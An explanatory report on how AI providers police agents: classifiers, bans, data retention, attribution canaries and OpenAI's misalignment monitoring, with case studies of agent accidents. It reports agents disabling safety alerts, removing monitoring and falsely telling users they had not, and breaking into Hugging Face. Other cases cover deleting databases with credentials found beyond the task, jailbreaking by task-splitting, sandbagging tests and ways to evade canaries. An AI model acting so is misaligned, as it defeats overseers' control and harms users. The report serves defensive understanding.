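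The restriction remained. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and leave it open to everyone else. Software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

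### Fewer false alarms

At launch, Fable 5's openly applied safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions so it could release the model sooner.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block that August. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5.

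Anthropic updated its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, and Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone. Penetration testing and writing exploits still trigger a fallback unless the customer has joined one of Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's because it chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

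The reductions help honest users, but they don't measure how much misuse the classifiers miss. Anthropic expects people to keep finding workarounds and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them.

### OpenAI's warning and seven-day deadline

Someone whose request fails at midnight can try again the next night. To deal with repeated attempts, OpenAI introduced an escalating process with GPT-5. Its guide still describes the process in terms of that model:

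1. OpenAI sorts each request into a level of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

OpenAI can also act against individual users of an operator's product. It may first delay a streamed answer until an extra check has finished. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks the user's safety identifier. These restrictions currently cover suspicious biological or chemical activity.

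OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a similar process for models that the company classifies as high or critical risk in cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews the traffic. If the operator sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person; otherwise, the suspension may cover the entire organisation. An operator who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven days are up.

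The hire shop could therefore lose its agent because of what a stranger writes to it. OpenAI suggests identifying each user by a hash of their email address, which is a code that doesn't reveal the address. Doing this for every sender would limit the damage, but it wouldn't stop a determined sender, who can quickly open another email account. OpenAI expects operators to keep blocked users from returning under a new account, yet a shop that takes email from anyone has no real way to do this.

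A mistaken block could also last indefinitely, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. The customer would need a person at the shop to answer her from then on.

A person also needs to read the warning email. If OpenAI sends it to the mailbox that the agent answers overnight, the agent might reply as if it were a routine enquiry, and the owner would first learn of the problem when OpenAI ended access.

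Anthropic similarly accepts hashed user IDs with each request. Its *API Safeguards Tools* advises operators to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break Anthropic's rules, and offers a free filter that can detect harmful prompts in real time. It also suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts or a fixed body of documents, which would suit a shop whose agent only needs to talk about hire equipment.

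### What providers keep and what they can investigate

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so checking them one at a time will miss it. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through, or spread the steps of an intrusion over several accounts. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. It also looks for unusual spikes in activity and compares its records with outside reports of attacks.

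This kind of search needs stored data, which some customers don't want a provider to hold. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this, but so does a criminal. The arrangements differ in how much the provider can reconstruct later:

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | What it can look for |
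|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard rule for its Mythos-class models | Requests and answers for 30 days, or longer if its systems flag them or the law requires it | Patterns across requests and accounts |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | The classifiers' results, and content only where needed to obey the law or combat misuse | Accounts that repeatedly trigger classifiers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage | Patterns over a period of traffic; flags go to the customer |
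| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or answers, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Signs of misuse in each interaction separately |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or answers | Risks that emerge across interactions |

Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to Mythos-class models, which include Fable, on every platform that offers them. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when it is automatically flagged, and Anthropic records each time they do.

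Many companies in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise, which the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Under it, Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends what it finds to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

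The compromise works well when the misuse comes from a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. It works less well when the customer itself is responsible, because the warning then goes to the people misusing the model. This risk is smaller because the classifiers still run in real time and Anthropic offers the arrangement to enterprises whose identity it knows.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ordinary zero data retention, so it can count how often an account triggered the cyber classifier. But it may not have the text needed to tell whether the customer was attacking a system or defending one.

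OpenAI had the same difficulty. Its earlier safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluated each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions while preserving zero data retention, and planned to begin introducing it in September. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps most customer content out of its abuse logs but leaves more platform features available than zero data retention does.

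The hire shop probably has none of these arrangements, which providers grant to eligible or approved customers. The provider therefore keeps the shop's emails in its logs for a time, where they could help anyone investigating the midnight sender.

### An espionage campaign through Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspects is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, as Chocron and colleagues recount. Anthropic reported that the attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in mainly for a few important decisions.

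The attackers got Claude to help by splitting the campaign into tasks that looked innocent and by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Checking each request separately is a poor way to catch this, because a hired security tester would take many of the same steps.

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after the first detection.

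Ten days is reasonably quick for an investigation of this size, but an agent can copy a great deal of data in that time. The provider limited and explained the damage to organisations the attackers had already entered, but acted too late to prevent those break-ins.

Attackers can also split their work between model providers. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Each provider's logs would cover only the part of such an operation that used its own service, however long the provider kept them.

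### Bans and successful appeals

Most enforcement is more routine. In the first half of 2026, the latest period with published figures, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
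| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |

The last row could mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those it bans. Only about one in thirty bans led to an appeal in each period, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts may not contest every ban. Some appeals decided in 2026 may also concern earlier bans.

The total also doesn't separate businesses on the API from people who use Claude's chat apps, so the hire shop can't use it to estimate how likely it is to lose its account by mistake. But 42,000 reversals in six months is enough to justify a plan for answering customers by hand during an appeal.

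### Tracing an agent to its account

The methods above all start from traffic that the provider already finds suspicious. A victim usually starts with an abusive message or an overloaded server and doesn't know which account is behind it. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link such incidents to the account responsible, which they call agent attribution.

Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending threatening messages to a shopkeeper. She reports it to an organisation with authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. Investigators reply to the agent and include a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's harness passes the reply to its model, so the code ends up in the provider's logs. The investigators then give the provider the code and the time of the message. The provider searches for the code in sessions active around that time and finds the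 account running the agent.

The researchers call such a marker a canary. In their tests, a plain code worked whenever it reached the model. The search recovered every code they had put into conversations and the responses of test servers. Some codes never reach the model because the software that prepares a web page for an agent can remove parts of the text. Codes in visible text survived this better than codes in hidden parts of a page.

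A malicious operator can remove anything that looks like a code, so the researchers also tested markers based on meaning. Investigators might write with a certain mood, topic and habit of speech that are each common but rarely appear together. The provider then uses a classifier to find sessions with enough of these features. With five features spread across each conversation or web page, the method found 96% to 97% of the marked sessions when nobody tried to evade it.

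It also falsely matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. If 10,000 other conversations were active during the search, that would leave 150 innocent accounts or sessions to rule out. A stricter test that required six of nine features to match cut the false matches to 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked conversations.

An operator who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote every one it found reduced detection in conversations from 96% to 19%. With nine features and a looser matching rule than the strict test, the same attack left detection at about 85%. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which will make a scammer's agent less convincing.

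The method works only if the provider keeps logs that link sessions to accounts, accepts requests from the investigators and searches honestly. Investigators who don't know which company runs the model have to ask several. A provider that keeps no text has nothing to search afterwards, and the method doesn't work on operators who run a model on their own computers. The tests used synthetic conversations, so the error rates in real traffic could be different.

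Unlike a misuse classifier, attribution doesn't depend on what the operator intended. It could be used to identify a harasser or the owner of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent equally well, and an honest owner has no reason to remove the code. The hire shop would gain little from attribution, because its customers already know whose agent wrote to them.

### What the checks make of a mistaken refund

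Suppose the hire shop's agent pays £80 to the wrong Mr Patel. The email is polite, the tool call contains a valid booking number, and the amount is normal. Nothing in the exchange matches Anthropic's refusal categories. OpenAI's warnings concern biological, chemical and cyber risks, so the agent could make the same mistake every night without triggering a warning.

The call that deleted every booking would look just as harmless, and a classifier trained to find malware would be unlikely to flag it. The provider might later be able to use its logs to help explain what happened, but that wouldn't restore the bookings.

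Some deliberate misuse also gets past these checks because the text alone doesn't reveal it. A customer who wants a refund for a sander might forge a cancellation notice that reads exactly like a real one. The shop has to check the notice against its own records or ask the driver who delivered the sander.

A check for misuse could still catch an accident by chance. If a fault sends the agent through a year of past bookings, the rise in traffic might look like someone using a stolen key, and a provider that looks for unusual spikes might investigate. But 200 wrong refunds spread over an ordinary day's emails would cause no spike, and a reviewer who did read the traffic would be checking for misuse rather than mistakes.

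## Monitoring for agents that misread their instructions

OpenAI also runs misalignment monitoring, which looks for agents that act outside their instructions or permissions, whether or not anyone meant harm. Since September 2026 it has covered customers who build tool-using agents on GPT-6 Astra. It is the closest thing to outside review of an agent's work among the safeguards in OpenAI's API, but the review may finish after the agent has acted.

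### From OpenAI's own agents to its customers'

OpenAI first used this kind of monitoring on its own staff's coding agents. By March 2026, it was checking those agents' reasoning during real work for signs of deception or drift, according to ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (2026).

In July, OpenAI admitted that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks on a practice target. While attempting some of the hardest problems, they compromised a real company's systems without anyone asking them to.

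OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten its controls. Astra had no part in the break-in, but OpenAI later extended monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools, including training and evaluation runs. A serious flag pages a person who can stop the work. The customer version of the monitoring, launched with Astra on 3 September, is modelled on the internal version, but customers must supply the person who responds to flags.

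### What the monitor reads

The monitor is a set of classifiers that read the conversation, the agent's tool calls and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts). OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes the purpose as checking whether an agent has understood its instructions when the consequences could be serious, such as when it opens sensitive data, sends that data somewhere or makes destructive changes.

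Suppose the hire shop lets its agent send customers copies of their own invoices. A builder asks for "the invoices for this year", and the agent exports every customer's invoices and attaches the file. The tool call shows a large export. The reasoning may show why; for instance, the model may have taken the request to mean the whole table. The classifiers can compare both with the shop's instructions and flag a mismatch that looks serious.

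An operator would struggle to build the same check, because OpenAI gives developers only summaries of the model's reasoning. In AISI's tests, which OpenAI published alongside its own, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

Refunds aren't among OpenAI's three examples. The list is open-ended, so the monitor may well flag a payment that plainly contradicts the instructions, but the shop can't count on it. The monitor also can't detect a mistake that leaves no trace in the text. If the agent pays the wrong Mr Patel and its reasoning shows no doubt that he is the right one, the payment will look consistent with both the instructions and the reasoning.

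### What the operator receives

If a flag is serious enough, OpenAI can end the conversation. The harness's next request fails with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". This error will set off an ordinary alarm for failed requests, unlike a refusal from one of Anthropic's classifiers.

OpenAI tells developers to stop carrying out actions from that conversation, keep the records, and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what they wanted. The harness shouldn't retry automatically. Many harnesses retry failed requests, so the developer has to make an exception for this code. Restarting the job could cause a second refund, as it could after a classifier's refusal.

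The operator can also sign up for alerts. OpenAI sends these through a webhook, a message to a web address that the operator's software monitors. The message contains only an identification number, which the software uses to fetch the details. These include a category of concern, the request and response involved, and whether OpenAI has registered a block on the conversation. A registered block doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. OpenAI warns that the alerts aren't a complete history.

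The hire shop would need a public web address and some code to receive these messages, and it would have to set them up for each project on its account. Whoever wrote the harness could do this. But if an alert only sends a notification, one that arrives overnight will probably go unread until morning. It would be more useful if the receiving software switched off the refund and deletion tools as soon as an alert arrived.

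The agent should not have access to that software. Engadget reports that on 3 October 2026, an OpenAI employee told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent treated this as a reason to disable the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating and told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI is now making its monitoring harder to disable. The hire shop's agent has no access to OpenAI's classifiers, but if it had a login to the shop's server, it could disable the alert software.

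### Which requests OpenAI monitors

Monitoring coverage depends on which API the harness uses to call the model. OpenAI recommends its Responses API for agents, but many programs still use the older Chat Completions API.

| How the harness sends requests | Monitored? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with preserved context | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API without preserved context | Yes, with alerts if the operator has set them up | No |
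| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Three features count as preserving context: persisted reasoning, which carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next; a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open between requests; and compaction, which is OpenAI's method of shortening a long conversation. With any one of these, OpenAI can recognise a new request as part of a conversation it has flagged, and refuse it. Without them, it can't reliably connect the requests, so it can warn the operator but can't block later requests, even if the operator has set up alerts.

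OpenAI's documents differ slightly on the middle row. The help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only requests with preserved context as monitored, while the developer guide and Astra's system card also include requests without it. Either way, an operator who wants OpenAI to be able to stop the agent needs preserved context.

The last row affects Astra less than it seems to. OpenAI left out Chat Completions because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time, and according to OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models, tool calls on Astra require the Responses API. An Astra agent could fall into that row only if its harness treated ordinary text from the model as commands. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still call tools through Chat Completions with their reasoning switched off.

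Moving a Luna agent to the Responses API may not help, however. OpenAI describes the monitor as a feature of its Astra models. When it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, it gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, which suggests that misalignment monitoring wasn't included.

GPT-6.2 doesn't seem to have changed the rules for each interface, since OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models still linked to the same monitoring page on 25 November. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes the company's "strongest safeguards yet" for both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. That may mean the monitor now covers Sol, but a shop choosing Sol should ask OpenAI before relying on the monitor.

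### A deletion and sixty refunds

The hire shop's two worst nights would go very differently under this system.

On the first night, the agent tries to remove a duplicate booking, leaves the number blank and deletes every booking. On the second, the delivery van has broken down, and the owner tells the agent to refund the £10 delivery charge to 60 customers who had to collect their own tools. The agent instead refunds the whole £80 hire, overpaying each customer by £70. It works through the list in one long conversation, issuing a refund every two minutes.

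Assume that the monitor flags both mistakes, and that the flag on the refunds takes effect after ten minutes. (OpenAI doesn't commit to a time in its guide.)

| Setup | Every booking deleted | Sixty refunds of £80 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with preserved context | Bookings lost; the next request fails | Stops after five refunds; £350 overpaid |
| Responses API without preserved context | Bookings lost; an alert follows | Alert after five refunds; £4,200 overpaid if nobody acts on it |
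| Chat Completions API | Bookings lost; no alert | £4,200 overpaid; no alert |

The monitor runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reads. The harness runs the deletion as soon as the tool call arrives, and the database may finish in less than a second, so a classifier that starts reading at that point is unlikely to be in time. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet either. The model's reasoning concerns one duplicate booking, and the tool call contains a blank. The scale of the mistake appears only when the tool reports that it has deleted several thousand records. If it reports just "ok", the monitor may never have anything to flag.

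The monitor has more time and better evidence with the refunds. The owner's instruction mentions a £10 delivery charge, but the agent requests an £80 refund every two minutes. Stopping the run at any point saves the money the agent hasn't yet paid out.

This example makes the monitor look more effective than it would usually be, because the shop's work normally arrives as separate emails. If the agent misreads the refund rules and overpays 60 customers in 60 different conversations, each conversation ends before a slow check can stop it. OpenAI's block also applies only to the flagged conversation, so the agent could repeat the same misunderstanding in the next email, and the monitor would have to detect it again. The harness should therefore respond to one of these errors by suspending all refunds until someone has looked into it.

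A check that must finish before each action would suit the deletion better. OpenAI has something like this for its own products. It adapted Codex's reviewing model for dots, the always-on agents it launched in September, which work across email and other connected apps. The misalignment monitor also covers dots. Operators who build a similar agent on the API have to add the advance check themselves.

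The delay would hardly matter to the hire shop. If each check took five seconds, the four tool calls in the floor-sander case would take 20 seconds longer, and the customer wasn't expecting an answer before morning. But the reviewer would need to know that a blank booking number means "all". In OpenAI's tests on transcripts it had edited to contain forbidden actions, the reviewer also did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, which is when an agent is likely to misread its instructions.

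### False alarms and conversations that can't continue

A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. OpenAI warns that the monitor may stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and jobs with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It set the thresholds conservatively, apparently because it prefers some unnecessary stops to missed incidents, and plans to keep adjusting them.

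Astra's system card gives no false-alarm rate for customers, but OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks shows why the threshold for stopping an agent matters. The internal monitor gave 13.6% of Astra's attempts a low-severity flag, often for problems such as overstating its confidence. If OpenAI stopped a conversation for every such flag, and the monitor flagged the hire shop's emails at the same rate, the agent would stop 27 times a day. OpenAI intervenes only when an issue looks potentially severe, and serious flags were roughly 200 times rarer in that simulation. Severe flags can be wrong too, and only false positives and artificial tests have ever triggered the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

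Unlike ChatGPT and Codex, the API has no general way to let a stopped task continue. Once the monitor ends a conversation, the operator has to work out which steps the agent completed and either start a new conversation or finish the job by hand.

At the hire shop, a false alarm on a single email delays one reply. But if the harness suspends the whole agent after every alarm, as a cautious owner might want, a false alarm at midnight leaves the rest of the night's mail unanswered. Suspending only refunds and deletions would be a sensible compromise, since the agent could still tell people when the shop opens.

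Operators with zero data retention may get less help in judging whether a stop was justified. OpenAI still monitors their requests, but it may leave the reason for an alert blank because it has promised not to store their content. Any reason it does give describes a category of concern and doesn't include a transcript. A bank using this arrangement would need its own log of the agent's actions to find out what went wrong.

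### What OpenAI has published about detection

Astra's system card reports laboratory tests of monitoring, but it doesn't give a detection rate for mistakes by customers' agents. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with access to the model's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on coding tasks on purpose, the first layer of the company's own monitoring system caught fewer than half of the cases, even though nobody had told the model to hide what it was doing.

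Neither test is strong evidence about refunds, because in both the model was deliberately doing something wrong. The contrast between them is still useful, because an attack on a server is hard to mistake for anything else, while poor work can look like an honest failure. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable from the actions alone, so the shop might expect the monitor to flag an agent that announces it is wiping the database and to miss one that misjudges who deserves a refund. OpenAI has also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

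OpenAI relies mainly on training the model well and treats the monitor as a secondary protection. It values the monitor most as a way of learning how its models misbehave. That is reasonable for a company that can use what it learns in the next round of training. The hire shop would eventually benefit from that training, but it would still have to recover its £4,200.

### Operators who use Anthropic or Google

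Operators on Claude or Gemini may not have an equivalent. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also alert the customer's own staff, but they and Google's classifiers screen for misuse, so neither is likely to flag a refund of £80 instead of £10.

An operator choosing a provider for its monitoring could ask whether the provider checks for agents that exceed their instructions, whether it can stop them, and whether it tells the customer. The answers may differ between a provider's finished products and its API, as they do at OpenAI.

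### The cost and privacy of wider coverage

OpenAI began this monitoring with the model it considers most dangerous, the first to reach its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Catching mistakes inside small businesses would instead mean prioritizing older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which are less careful and which nobody seems to be checking for misread instructions.

Cost is one reason not to monitor everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost of monitoring Astra as significant, without giving a figure. A monitor reads roughly the same amount of text whether the model that wrote it is cheap or expensive. Suppose reading the hire shop's 2,000 daily calls costs $8. The calls themselves cost about $64 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so monitoring would add an eighth. On GPT-6.2 Sol, at the $2 and $10 per million tokens that CoinGape reports, the calls cost $16, and monitoring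 would add half. Many small operators choose a cheap model to save money, and might decline to pay that much more for a check that would have missed the deletion.

Privacy is a smaller obstacle when the monitor checks one conversation at a time, because the provider already has to process the text to answer it. OpenAI runs the monitor even on customers with zero data retention, and still keeps that commitment. Detecting patterns across conversations raises more privacy concerns. To notice that an agent had overpaid 60 customers in 60 separate emails, OpenAI would have to compare those conversations and keep at least some information about each. Many businesses would accept this for refunds on floor sanders, but a clinic whose agent answers patients' questions might reasonably refuse.

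A provider could reduce both costs by monitoring cheaper models only when an agent pays money, deletes something or sends data out. Most of the hire shop's lookups would then go unread. But the provider would have to rely on the operator's tool descriptions to decide which calls to check, and those descriptions may not show what a tool can do.

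## Agent accidents checked against each safeguard

Coding agents deleted a company's live database in April 2026, the data behind a developer's website in July, and another developer's home directory in August. All three agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The owners described each accident in enough detail to check which safeguards applied and whether any could have prevented the deletion.

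### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its coding agent came from Cursor, which built the harness and ran it on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This made Cursor the operator and PocketOS its customer. PocketOS was also a customer of Railway, a hosting company that stored its data but had no part in building or running the agent.

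On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
2. It needed an API token to do that, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
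3. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's API carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds, which doesn't seem to include the time the agent spent searching for the token. It also erased the backups Railway kept with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

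Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had disaster backups at another site, which Crane hadn't known about when he wrote his post.

Reports disagree about how much data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a three-month gap in the data after the recovery. But Railway says the customer has all its data again, and Crane also announced that the data had been recovered. The claim of a gap probably comes from Crane's original post, which he wrote while still relying on the old backup.

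Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but Crane gave that figure as the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

Railway has published the command and confirmed that the token had the broadest access Railway offers. The details of the task, the agent's instructions and the customers' losses come from Crane. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly by the time the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

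### The safeguards around PocketOS

| Safeguard | In place in April 2026? | Could it have acted in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes | No |
| Volume limits | Yes | No, the deletion took one command |
| Approval of commands | Cursor advertised it; Railway's API had none | Yes |
| Model restraint | Yes | Yes, but it failed |
| Misuse classifiers | Probably | Yes, if they had recognised the danger |
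| Misalignment monitoring | No | Perhaps |
| Delayed deletion through Railway's API | No, Railway added it days later | Yes, by making the deletion reversible |

Anthropic could have acted under its policy only after the deletion, and even the stricter version that took effect in November has no rule on backups or narrow permissions. Anthropic's volume limits probably applied to Cursor's whole account and couldn't have blocked an individual command.

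An approval step had the best chance of preventing the deletion. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and a Plan Mode that keeps the agent read-only until the user approves. Crane doesn't say which settings he was using. Clauday's unsigned digest, *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, says he worked only in Plan Mode. If that is right, Cursor's software allowed a deletion in a read-only mode. This is possible, since Crane also reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025. But the digest is weak evidence, and without an explanation from Cursor, nobody outside the company can tell whether the approval step failed or was switched off.

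The model could have stopped when it chose deletion as a fix, when it looked for a token, or when it wrote the command. Its instructions prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, and the model would have had to apply the same caution there.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the principles it had violated. Many headlines called the reply a confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* treats it more sceptically, as the output of an obsequious chatbot. The explanation a model gives after an accident is weak evidence of its cause. But if the agent did mistake the volume for a staging copy, training it to be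 careful with live data might not have prevented the deletion.

Misuse classifiers had some chance of stopping the deletion too, since an intruder might also search for a token and use it to delete a database. But coding agents routinely open configuration files and use keys, so a classifier that blocked this would block a lot of ordinary work. None of the accounts mentions a classifier intervening.

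OpenAI didn't offer misalignment monitoring to customers until September, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have an equivalent. Such a monitor would have had more evidence of a problem at PocketOS than in the hire shop's case of the blank booking number. The PocketOS agent had a job in staging but searched unrelated files for a credential, which was suspicious even before it deleted anything. Crane doesn't say how long the search took, so it's unclear whether the monitor could have finished its check before the deletion. Any alert would presumably have gone to Cursor, which would then have had to contact PocketOS.

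Railway had a better safeguard but hadn't applied it to its API. Customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups.

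### The July database loss

In late July, a developer using Claude Opus 5 to rework some pages on a personal website gave it direct access to his live database, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The database was empty about ten minutes later.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of a database. The "prisma migrate diff" command compares two versions of that structure and may need a shadow database, a disposable one in which Prisma can rebuild the tables. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

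*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an accident that affected all 22 tables in a developer's database, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma began rebuilding the tables from outdated files that left out two of them. The agent then stopped to check the damage and told the developer that the database was gone and that this was its own fault. The developer, whose Reddit post is the source of this account, recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

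As at PocketOS, the policy and the volume limits were irrelevant. The developer had waived approvals by letting the agent run commands alone, but an approval request might not have prevented the accident. "Migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison, and to see the danger he would have had to notice the live database address in the wrong field and know what Prisma does with it. A misuse classifier is unlikely to have flagged the use of a common database tool.

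The model's restraint came too late to prevent the wipe because the model hadn't recognised the command as destructive. It reported the damage promptly and, as far as anyone can tell, honestly. An outside monitor could in principle have spotted the error in the command, but one running alongside the agent would probably have finished its check after the wipe.

On 17 July, Prisma (2026) extended its existing safety checkpoint for AI agents to a command whose options explicitly allow data loss. The command in this accident had no such warning in its name. On 30 July, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 would remove the shadow database. This would eliminate the danger without relying on the agent or the developer to notice it.

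### The August deletion and the switch of models

The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted to stop agents from filling his disk with temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable 5 to give each agent its own part of the temporary folder, which the computer could clear later. He told Fable its first script was overcomplicated. Fable then started an adversarial review he hadn't asked for, in which a model looks for weaknesses in the design.

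*Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes a review that triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice. The first time, the work passed from Fable to Opus 5, and the second time it passed to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a deletion script with a protection meant to confine it to the temporary folder. It tested the script on Guillemot's home directory, where he kept his files, and the protection failed.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the size of the loss, which Guillemot's thread doesn't mention, and a slightly different cause. In this version, the test passed, and the script correctly identified the home directory as something it must not delete. But the next step, meant to clean up after the test, reused a variable that still contained the path to the home directory, and deleted the directory instead. The Chinese outlet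 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) gives the same version.

The two versions disagree about which step failed, but in both, an agent ran a real deletion command with access to the real home directory. An empty folder would have worked just as well for the test.

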